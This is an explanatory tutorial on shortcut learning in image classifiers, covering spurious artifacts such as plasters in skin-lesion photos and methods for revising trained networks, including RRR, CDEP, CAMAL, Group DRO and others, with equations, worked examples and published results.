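# Removing Annotated Shortcuts from Trained Image Classifiers

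## Shortcuts, bias annotations and what it means to revise a trained classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process a picture through successive layers of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. This process favours any feature that helps to predict the label, including features that have nothing to do with the task. For example, if dermatologists photographed harmless moles with a plaster beside them and melanomas mostly without one, a network can lower its training error by detecting plasters and predicting "benign" when it finds one.

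A feature is spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but gives no valid reason for the prediction. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is a shortcut. The concrete thing in the image, such as a plaster, a ruler, a timestamp or a shift in brightness, is an artifact. Model revision means changing a trained network so that it stops using a shortcut. Revision methods differ in which part of the network they change and in what a person must supply beforehand. All of them risk weakening the network's use of valid features along with the spurious one.

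### How a shortcut arises, and why ordinary tests miss it

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the mechanism by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the team broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the pictures marks shape as the intended one. When several cues predict the label, networks tend to use the one that is easiest to fit. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious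 Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list background textures, colour casts and watermarks among the usual candidates in images.

Developers normally test a classifier on pictures they set aside at random before training. These pictures have the same correlations as the training pictures, so a shortcut works nearly as well on them. Real collections usually contain a few counterexamples, but too few to change the average much. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. An ordinary network reached 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The 4,795 training pictures included 56 waterbirds on land, and the network classified every training picture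 correctly. Evidently a large network can fit a few dozen exceptions individually and still use the shortcut for the other pictures.

Dermatology offers a well-documented medical example of shortcut learning. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a standard source of training images for skin cancer classifiers. An elliptical coloured patch appeared near the lesion in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The team trained a standard network on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, where it recognised 90.2% of the malignant lesions (sensitivity) and 75.0% of the benign ones (specificity). Neither figure shows the effect of the patches, but specificity was 99.9% for benign lesions with a patch and 53.7%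 for those without.

The team then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images without covering the lesions. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, meaning the classifier missed most of the cancers. When the team instead filled the same spots with artificially generated skin, sensitivity did not drop comparably, so the patches themselves caused the errors.

The gap between 99.9% and 53.7% nevertheless overstates the effect of the shortcut. When Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out of the benign images, specificity on those images fell to 78.8%, still far above the 53.7% for benign lesions that had never had a patch. They suspect that patches occur mostly beside lesions that are easy to recognise as harmless. Comparing two versions of the same image isolates the effect of the artifact, which a comparison between different images mixes with the difficulty of the lesions.

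*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes an experiment of the second kind with real photographs. The investigators photographed the same 130 lesions with and without violet ink from a surgical marker, and tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device. Its specificity fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it. The ink pushed predictions towards "malignant", perhaps because melanomas in the training images had ink markings more often than benign lesions did.

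### What annotators can mark

A correction method needs a person or a program to identify the artifact. A sample-level label records whether a picture contains a plaster. A mask, also called a spatial annotation, marks which pixels belong to the plaster. The mask includes the information in the label, since an empty mask means that there is no plaster, but the label doesn't give the plaster's location. Masks take longer to make, because a person has to outline the object instead of ticking a box. Software can help, but the masks are less precise. Nauta and colleagues reused masks from a program that looked for regions whose colour differed from average skin. They found that some masks missed the edges of the plaster, so they enlarged all of them.

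A mask cannot isolate every artifact. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) separates well-localised objects, such as plasters and rulers, from slight colour or brightness shifts caused by different scanners. A brightness shift affects every pixel, so its mask would cover the whole image, including the lesion, and a method that made the network ignore the masked area would leave it no usable part of the image. When Pahde and colleagues brightened some of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, they reported no result in that experiment for the one method in their comparison that depends on masks. Even an artifact with clear edges can be a problem if it overlaps the lesion, because the masked pixels then also contain valid information.

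Sample-level labels work for both kinds. Delzer and Bender use tissue images from two hospitals, one set with a pink cast and the other more purple, and the label records the hospital. For a continuous quantity such as brightness, someone has to choose a cut-off first. Neither annotation shows that a feature is spurious, which is a judgement about the task. For example, a dermatologist's pen mark has a medical meaning, although it does not affect whether the lesion is malignant.

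The class and the sample-level label together divide a dataset into groups. Two classes and one artifact give four groups: benign with a plaster, benign without one, malignant with a plaster, and malignant without one.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 500 benign and 500 malignant images, with a plaster in 450 of the benign images and 10 of the malignant ones. A classifier that labels every image with a plaster benign and every other image malignant gets 450 benign and 490 malignant images right, so its overall accuracy is 94%. It misclassifies all 50 benign images without a plaster and all 10 malignant images with one. If a revised classifier ignores plasters and judges 88% of the lesions correctly in every group, its overall accuracy is 88%, and someone choosing by overall accuracy would keep the original.

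The loss of those six points is intended. The original classifier gained them by using the shortcut, which worked because the test set contains the correlation it relies on. The classifier did not use the lesion, so the revision did not damage any valid part of its rule.

Real classifiers usually use both sources of evidence. One might predict "benign" whenever there is a plaster and otherwise classify the lesion with 90% accuracy, which gives 93.6% on the same test set. If a revision brings its accuracy to 88% in every group, overall accuracy falls by 5.6 points. Removing only the shortcut would have given 90% in every group, so 3.6 of those points are the intended loss. The other 2.0 are collateral damage, lost because the revision also suppressed valid features.

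Overall accuracy cannot separate the two amounts. Measuring them separately requires a clean test set, which contains no artifact, and a biased test set, which shows the artifact whatever the class (some papers call it "poisoned"). A third check is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. The table assumes that all 1,000 lesions are available both with and without a plaster. Its last row shows a half-finished revision, which correctly classifies 95% of benign and 65% of malignant images with a plaster, and 88% of images without one.

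| Classifier | Ordinary test set | Clean test set | Biased test set | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster rule only | 94.0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Plaster rule, otherwise reads the lesion | 93.6% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Revised without damage | 90.0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Revised with some damage | 88.0% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Half revised | 90.9% | 88% | 80% | 65% |

For the mixed classifier in the second row, clean accuracy measures how well it reads lesions, and the fall from 90% to 88% after revision shows that this ability was damaged. Biased accuracy measures whether a plaster still causes errors. The half-revised classifier would score reasonably well on both, and it beats the two complete revisions on the ordinary test set. However, it still classifies 35% of the melanomas beside a plaster as benign. Its good results on benign images partly hide this failure in the biased average,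 so only the worst-group figure shows it clearly.

These measures also have weaknesses. A missing plaster can serve as evidence of malignancy, as in the first row, where the rule classifies every clean image as malignant. Clean accuracy before revision can therefore reflect the shortcut as well as valid knowledge. Worst-group accuracy is often based on very few images. In the example, the ordinary test set contains only ten malignant lesions with a plaster, so one image changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. Delzer and Bender report worst-group accuracy alongside the mean of the four group accuracies, which gives every group equal weight regardless of size.

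### Activations, gradients and heatmaps

Accuracy on altered pictures shows that a classifier depends on an artifact. To change that dependence, a method has to work on the network's internal quantities. A picture enters the network as a list of pixel values, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list. Deeper layers tend to respond to more complex content, such as a mouth or a watermark.

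A gradient measures how much an output would change if a particular number, such as a pixel, an activation or a weight, changed slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Fine-tuning continues training on an already trained network, often with some layers frozen, meaning that their weights stay fixed. To build their skin classifier, Nauta and colleagues took a pretrained network, froze the layers that extract features from the picture, and trained only the final classification layers on the skin images. The classifier still learned the shortcut, so the frozen features must already have been able to indicate a coloured patch, and the final layers only had to learn to use them.

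Attribution methods estimate how much each pixel or internal feature contributed to a prediction. Laid over the picture in colour, the pixel scores form a heatmap. One simple method uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, and in the surgical-ink experiment heatmaps of this type linked the false alarms to the ink. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

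$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output score among the input pixels. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output score. A gradient instead measures how sensitive the output score is to a small change in the input.

Artifact relevance is the share of a heatmap's attribution that falls inside the artifact's mask. If 30% of the attribution lies on the plaster, artifact relevance is 0.3, and a successful revision should lower it. Pahde and colleagues compute it with LRP and report it alongside clean and biased accuracy. The artifact's size matters when interpreting the value, because evenly spread attribution would give about 0.2 for a mask covering a fifth of the image. The measure is unavailable for brightness shifts, which have no useful mask. Heatmaps are also not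 very informative when two features occupy the same pixels, as tissue texture and colour cast do in the hospital images.

### Revising, retraining and deleting

Developers can also repair the training data and retrain. Nauta and colleagues tried this by painting the patches out of all their training images. After retraining, pasting patches into malignant test images still reduced sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%, a smaller drop than before. They suggest that the retrained network responded unreliably to patches because its training images contained none. This is plausible, and it suggests that removing an artifact from the data does not make a network ignore it. Retraining also requires the full training set and can take a lot of compute. Model revision instead starts from the existing weights. A method may fine-tune them with a modified loss or a different selection of images, or it may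 edit weights or activations directly, for example using a concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activation space that represents the artifact.

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained network, for instance to honour a legal right to be forgotten. It is judged by how closely the result matches a network retrained from scratch without those data. Model revision sounds similar, but it targets a decision rule rather than the influence of particular images. In a training set with the proportions of the plaster example, the 450 benign images with a plaster would also supply most of what the network could learn about harmless lesions, so deleting their influence would remove that knowledge along with the shortcut.

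Unlearning can remove the wrong thing when a network already relies on a shortcut. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a standard unlearning method to try to erase one whole class from networks trained on biased images. They found that the method mainly removed the bias attribute, such as the water behind a waterbird. Accuracy should have fallen on all images of the class, but it rose on those without the usual attribute.

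## Penalising attention to annotated image regions

A mask gives the position of an artifact, and a training program can use it to penalise reliance on those pixels. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed the method that later papers call RRR in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The network still receives the whole image, including the plaster, but its loss rises if small changes to the masked pixels would change its output. Ross and colleagues trained their networks this way from the start, but a developer can also revise a trained classifier by fine-tuning it with the same loss.

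### The RRR loss and one training step

Let $x_{nd}$ be pixel $d$ of image $n$, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

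The sum containing $y_{nk}$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the correct class gets a high probability. The $\lambda_2$ term keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small, a standard way to reduce overfitting. The $\lambda_1$ term is new and adds up the squared gradients at the masked pixels.

In each training step, the network first computes class probabilities for a batch of images in a forward pass. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to every pixel. The program multiplies these gradients by the mask, squares them, adds them up, and adds $\lambda_1$ times the result to the cross-entropy. It then differentiates this total with respect to the weights and adjusts them slightly to lower the loss. Differentiating the penalty means taking the gradient of a gradient, so RRR needs more time and memory than ordinary training.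 Images without a mask add nothing to the penalty, so annotators can mark just part of the dataset.

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ for how regular the lesion is and $x_2$ for how much plaster is visible, and applies the logistic function to the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to get the probability $p$ of "benign". The gradient of the two classes' summed log probabilities with respect to $x_2$ is $(1-2p)\,w_2$. With $p = 0.99$ and $w_2 = 2$, this is −1.96, and its square is 3.84. If training halves $w_2$ and raises $w_1$ enough to keep $p$ the same, the square falls to 0.96. The penalty therefore pushes $w_2$ towards zero while allowing $w_1$ to grow.

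The logarithm matters because the gradient of the plain probability would be $p(1-p)\,w_2$, about 0.02 in this example, so a network that was confident because of the plaster would incur almost no penalty. Ross and colleagues report that the logarithmic version performed best in practice. A network can still avoid the penalty by predicting $p = 0.5$, where $1-2p$ is zero. With a very large $\lambda_1$, which makes the cross-entropy negligible, Ross and colleagues' network did no better than chance.

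Developers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out images, but classifiers that use the shortcut score well on these images, so this method favours a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. They used $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most of their experiments, and changing it by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy.

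Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, uses handwritten digits with a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. When masks marked the squares and training penalised attention to them, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as on digits without squares, so removing the shortcut caused no visible loss of accuracy. A test on tables of numbers gave a similar result. The team joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours so that both predicted the label. The network's accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% without the flower columns. After training with a penalty on those columns, it did almost equally well with and without them.

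A further experiment suggests that the method may need few masks. The team built tiny images that two rules classified equally well, one based on the colours of the corners and the other on three pixels in the top row. The network learned the corner rule every time. To make it learn the other rule, the team needed corner masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty masked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

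All of these tests suit the method because the artifact and the valid feature occupy separate inputs. The experimenters also placed the artifacts themselves, so the masks are exact.

### Scoring the region in the forward pass

A pixel gradient describes the effect of a very small change. A plaster is a whole object with edges and texture, and a network might respond strongly to it while being almost insensitive to any single pixel. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise a score for the whole region instead. Their method is contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). For a group of pixels $S$, such as the plaster, it splits the network's output scores $g(x)$ into two parts:

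$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x)$$

Here $\beta_S$ is the contribution of the plaster and $\gamma_S$ is everything else. The program makes this split at the input and carries both parts through every layer. A layer that only multiplies and adds can process the parts separately, but other layers need a rule for dividing their output. The training loss is cross-entropy plus $\lambda\,\lVert \beta_S(x) - e\rVert_1$, where $e$ is the importance the region should have, which is zero for a plaster.

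CDEP needs only an ordinary gradient and can skip the gradient calculations for frozen early layers, which is convenient when fine-tuning only the last few layers of a large network. This advantage disappears when training the whole network. On a small digit classifier, one pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with RRR and 4.7 without a penalty. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which presents a rival method, argues that CDEP needs a custom rule for each type of layer, which may make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks.

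Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 images from the ISIC archive, which contains the coloured patches that Nauta and colleagues studied. A program divided each image into segments and marked those whose colour differed strongly from typical Caucasian skin. The team then froze the early layers of a pretrained network and trained the final layers with the penalty. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher malignancy score to a random malignant image than to a random benign one.

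On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 with ordinary training, 0.89 with CDEP, and 0.88 for a network trained only on images without patches. Selecting those training images requires a label for each image but no mask, so the masks added about 0.01 of AUC over the simpler annotation. RRR reached only 0.75, but memory limits prevented the team from tuning it widely, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reported that its accuracy on skin images was within 1.2 points of ordinary training.

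The experiment could not test for the most dangerous error, which is missing a melanoma because of a patch. Nauta and colleagues produced this error by pasting patches into malignant images, but the archive has no malignant lesions with patches, so neither test set could show whether the revised network still makes it. Heatmaps suggest that the network relied less on the patches after revision, but they also show that it still used rulers, which appear in roughly 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Nobody had masked the rulers, and a penalty on one artifact does not train a network to stop using another.

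### Letting a person mark wrong explanations

RRR and CDEP require someone to know the artifact in advance. Teso and Kersting proposed explanatory interactive learning, which collects this knowledge during training. The program shows a person an image with the network's prediction and an explanation, usually a heatmap, and the person can correct the prediction or the explanation. If the prediction is right but the heatmap highlights the plaster, the person marks the plaster as irrelevant, and the mark becomes a mask for further training. The person only has to annotate images whose explanations look wrong, and may notice an artifact that nobody expected. The procedure fails if the heatmap does not show the shortcut or if the person mistakes the shortcut for a valid feature.

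Schramowski and colleagues published a version for deep networks in 2020. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as penalising Grad-CAM heatmaps instead of pixel gradients. Grad-CAM weights each activation map in a late layer by its average gradient, then adds the maps up. The heatmap is smoother than a map of pixel gradients but much coarser, often with only 7 by 7 cells.

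This coarseness may be a disadvantage for small artifacts. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* compares several penalties on pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 58.3%, against 89.1% on pictures without squares. RRR recovered all of the loss, with 89.4%, but a Grad-CAM version reached only 78.6% and CDEP 76.7%. These two also had lower training accuracies, about 90% against 98.7% for RRR, so their penalties seem to have interfered with learning the clothes themselves.

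Ross and colleagues tried having an expert choose between trained networks instead of annotating images. The program trains one network, masks the pixels where its gradients are largest, and trains another that has to use other features. Repeating this gives a series of networks with different decision rules for the expert to inspect. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy on digits without squares, although nobody had marked a square. By the last round, some networks had started using the squares again. The approach requires extra training runs and still relies on an expert to recognise the valid rule.

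### What a mask has to cover

Many newer methods use masks of the object, such as the bird or the lesion, rather than the artifact, and penalise attribution everywhere else. This can deal with background artifacts that nobody has identified, which an artifact mask cannot do. But an object mask also treats all context as invalid, and does not protect against an artifact that overlaps the object.

Mask size has opposite effects for artifact masks and object masks. If an artifact mask is too small, the network can still use the exposed edge of the plaster, and if it is too large, the penalty also suppresses skin or lesion. An object mask that is too large lets the network use some of the background, while one that is too small removes valid features. A bounding box, a rectangle around the object, is quicker to draw than an outline but tends to include some background.

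Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use the object masks that many public datasets now include. If $a_{\text{in}}$ is the average heatmap value inside the object and $a_{\text{out}}$ the average outside, their loss for an image is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{out}} - a_{\text{in}})$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy. The loss rewards attribution on the object as well as penalising it elsewhere. Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap normally takes one backward pass per image. Hundal and colleagues add up the correct-class scores of the whole batch and run a single backward pass on the sum, which gives the same heatmaps at far lower cost.

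Hundal and colleagues compared their method with training on rough object regions from CLIP, a general model of images and text. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area that the heatmap and mask share divided by the area they cover together. With true masks, IoU was 67–81% for pets and flowers and 34–43% for breast ultrasound images, but with the CLIP regions it never exceeded 13%. A large gain is unsurprising because the loss directly rewards this overlap. For accuracy on new images, they claim only "improved or comparable" results across their 18 combinations of network and dataset.

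Automatic segmentation reduces the work of making masks, but its errors can cancel the benefit. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects without knowing the classification task. Some masks covered the scenery instead of the dog in front of it. The paper's table shows lower accuracy with SAM masks than without guidance on all four photo collections in VLCS, a standard benchmark, with drops of 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points, although Hong and colleagues write that adding the masks improved on training without guidance. Accuracy was higher when the team used each pixel's grey value as the target for the heatmap instead of SAM's masks, even though grey values have no particular connection to the object.

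Their own method, ALIGN, trains a second network to produce the masks. This network is trained to select regions that are enough for the classifier to predict the correct class, and without which its prediction becomes uncertain. ALIGN beat SAM masks on all four collections. When trained on one collection and tested on another, it beat ordinary training in eight of twelve cases and did worse in four. But the masks involve no human judgement about which features are valid. If a plaster reliably predicts "benign", it also meets the criterion for a good region, so the method could preserve the shortcut that a revision should remove.

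### Whether better heatmaps mean better generalisation

These methods assume that a classifier with less attribution on an artifact will also generalise better. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this by measuring both things in the same networks. They used masks of the valid region and compared five ways of applying them:

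- RRR penalises pixel gradients outside the valid region.
- GradMask also penalises gradients there, but takes them from the difference between the two class scores.
- ActDiff makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the region shuffled, and penalises the distance between the activations for the copy and the original.
- An adversarial method trains a second network to tell those activations apart and trains the classifier to prevent it.
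- A control simply trains on the shuffled copies and has no penalty on attribution or activations.

The assumption mostly held on artificial images with a misleading box in a corner. Ordinary networks relied on the box and got the test images completely wrong, because the box's meaning was reversed there. All four penalties moved the heatmaps off the box and improved generalisation. The control also generalised well, although its heatmaps still highlighted the box.

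The team then turned to chest X-rays. In one dataset, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, and the test set reversed this. The masks were circles that excluded the edges of the image, where the hospitals' images visibly differed. In the other dataset, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, and bounding boxes marked areas with pneumonia. In the results table, overlap is the IoU between the heatmap and the valid region, and the "no shortcut" columns show AUC for networks trained and tested on data without the correlation.

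| Method | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | Hospital: AUC, no shortcut | Beam: AUC | Beam: overlap | Beam: AUC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
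| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best heatmaps, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. ActDiff had the largest gain in AUC, but its heatmaps overlapped the diseased areas slightly less than those of the ordinary network. In the hospital data, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but the control had the highest AUC without improving the heatmaps. RRR barely changed the heatmaps in either dataset, so its failures are weak evidence of what better heatmaps would have achieved.

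The "no shortcut" columns show whether a penalty does harm when there is no correlation to remove. A useful penalty should leave AUC unchanged in this case, and GradMask and RRR nearly did. ActDiff removed the beam shortcut best but was also one of the most harmful methods when there was no shortcut. It lost 0.16 AUC in the pneumonia data and 0.30 in the hospital data, although the hospital result varied greatly between runs.

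Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn filters from the valid region that also respond to similar patterns outside it. Such a network can generalise well even though its heatmap spreads over the whole image. An artifact inside the region can also mislead a network whose heatmap looks perfect. They caution that they used small medical datasets with extreme shifts. In the pneumonia data, heatmaps from all methods also overlapped very little with the valid region, which makes it hard to judge what effect good heatmaps would have.

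A heatmap penalty may also raise accuracy for a reason unrelated to the marked region. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) found this in visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a picture. Such networks often ignore the picture and give the most common answer to that type of question. The benchmark VQA-CPv2 reveals this by changing how often each answer occurs between training and test. The method HINT uses records of where people looked to make the network more sensitive to relevant parts of the picture. It raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%.

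Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the human records inverted, so that HINT favoured the irrelevant regions, and accuracy was 48.0%. With random regions it was 48.1%. A second method, SCR, gave the same pattern. The team then replaced the regions with a loss that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, which gave 48.9% when applied to just 1% of the training data. All these interventions lowered training accuracy, and the team concludes that they helped by making the network rely less on the usual answers. On a dataset with unchanged answer frequencies, HINT reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

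HINT's correct answers depended on relevant regions more often with the true human records than with inverted or random ones, but accuracy was no different. Even with the true records, only 30% of its correct answers met the team's criterion for looking in the right place. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, dispute the wider conclusion. They argue that the image features these networks receive often lack the information needed to answer the question, so attending to the right region can't help. When they corrected for this, methods of this kind could be much more effective. Their objection concerns the potential of such methods and doesn't explain why random regions produced equal gains. Anyone revising an image classifier can run the same check by repeating the revision with randomly placed masks.

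Chen and colleagues offer more recent evidence for attribution penalties. Their method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that preserves the prediction on its own and weakens it when removed. If the most important region lies outside the object mask, the loss penalises its contribution. It also penalises any other regions outside the mask that add support for the prediction. On Saliency-Bench, a collection of photographs with object masks, the method raised the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-101, from 41.2% to 55.9%.

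To find out how much of the gain came from the penalty, the team tested two controls that used the same masks but no attribution loss. One randomly blanked out the background during training, and the other pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images. With blanking, ResNet-101 reached 56.3%, slightly more than with the penalty. Across three networks and two datasets, the penalty came first in three of the six comparisons and averaged 68.6%, against 67.6% for blanking and 67.4% for pasting. Its advantage was clearest on the larger dataset, ImageNet-S, where it beat the better control by more than two points for two of the networks. For one of those networks, though, ordinary fine-tuning came within half a point of the penalty, and the controls lost mainly because altering the backgrounds had hurt performance.

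The masks evidently contain useful information, but in most of these cases a developer could have used it without constraining the heatmaps. In the same experiments, better heatmaps didn't always bring better accuracy. For a vision transformer, Chen and colleagues adapted the penalty of Schramowski and colleagues by replacing Grad-CAM with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heatmap method for transformers. On ImageNet-S, this penalty increased the share of heatmaps that hit the object from 87% to 91%, but accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.1%. They measured accuracy on ordinary validation images, where background correlations can still help, so their results don't establish how far any of the methods removed a shortcut. They also warn that overlap with a mask doesn't prove what caused a prediction.

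### Why a full-image mask fails for a brightness shift

All of these penalties require some image region that the network may use freely. A brightness shift affects the whole image, so the mask must be 1 everywhere, and RRR then penalises sensitivity to the lesion as much as to anything else. Ross and colleagues note that such a mask only encourages small gradients. This can improve generalisation, but it gives the network no information about which feature is spurious.

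The penalty can even favour the shortcut. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the output at pixel $d$. If every pixel becomes brighter by a small amount $c$, the output changes by about $c\sum_d g_d$. A network is insensitive to brightness if its gradients add up to zero, which can happen when large positive and negative gradients cancel. RRR penalises $\sum_d g_d^2$, which is zero only if every gradient is zero.

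In an image with four pixels, an edge detector with gradients $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ doesn't react to overall brightness, and its penalty is 2. A brightness meter with gradients $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ reacts only to overall brightness, and its penalty is 0.25. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the meter's penalty shrinks to about 0.00002, while the edge detector's is still 2. This loss therefore penalises a shortcut that draws a little evidence from every pixel far less than a detector for the sharp border of a lesion.

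The other losses fail too. CDEP would attribute nearly all of the output to the masked region, so reducing that contribution to zero would erase the prediction. CAMAL would have no valid region for computing $a_{\text{in}}$.

Rieger and colleagues tested a related case by giving each handwritten digit its own colour in training and inverting the colours at test time. The colour covers the same pixels as the digit, so no mask can separate them. Ordinary training and RRR both scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. CDEP reached 31.0% with a different kind of annotation, a rule that penalised the contributions of single pixels, which reveal colour but not shape, and let the network use combinations of pixels. This works only if someone can state such a rule for the artifact. For a uniform brightness shift, the matching penalty would be $\big(\sum_d g_d\big)^2$, which measures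 sensitivity to one direction of change across the whole image and does not penalise the edge detector.

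## Retraining on samples labelled by group

Sample-level labels still divide the images into groups when a mask is useless, as with a brightness shift. A developer can then change how much each group counts in training, without computing any heatmaps. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the small groups that contradict the shortcut, such as malignant lesions with a plaster, have little influence.

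### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues, who built the Waterbirds dataset of birds pasted onto land and water, used it to study group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on the training images of group $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

Training on whichever group is currently worst can make the process unstable. Group DRO therefore keeps an importance $q_g$ for every group. These values start out equal and always add up to one. Each training step works as follows:

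1. The program computes the loss $L_g$ of each group on a batch of images.
2. It multiplies each $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $\eta_q$ sets how fast the importances change.
3. It divides all the $q_g$ by their sum.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

Suppose the four groups each start with an importance of 0.25 and $\eta_q$ is 0.5. Malignant lesions with a plaster have a loss of 2.0, benign lesions without one have a loss of 0.4, and the other two groups have a loss of 0.1 each. After one step, the importance of malignant lesions with a plaster rises to 0.45, while that of benign lesions without one falls to 0.20 and that of the other two groups falls to 0.17 each. If the loss on malignant lesions with a plaster stays high, their importance keeps growing. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the training time.

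With ordinary settings, minimising the worst group's loss was not enough. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men. The networks had memorised even the rare training images, so the training loss was close to zero in every group, leaving almost nothing to minimise.

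Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder by raising the penalty on large weights 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. A network trained this way cannot fit every image, so the training objective determines which errors it makes. Ordinary training performed poorly on the rare group, with a worst-group test accuracy of 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.7%. Group DRO worked about as well when training stopped after a single pass through the data, reaching 86.0% and 88.3%.

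The model still overfit small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell between training and test images by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is its number of training images, compensates for this. With $C = 2$, the best setting on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

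A simpler way to use the same labels is to sample every group equally often. With tuned settings, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. Most of Group DRO's improvement over ordinary training thus came from giving the groups equal weight.

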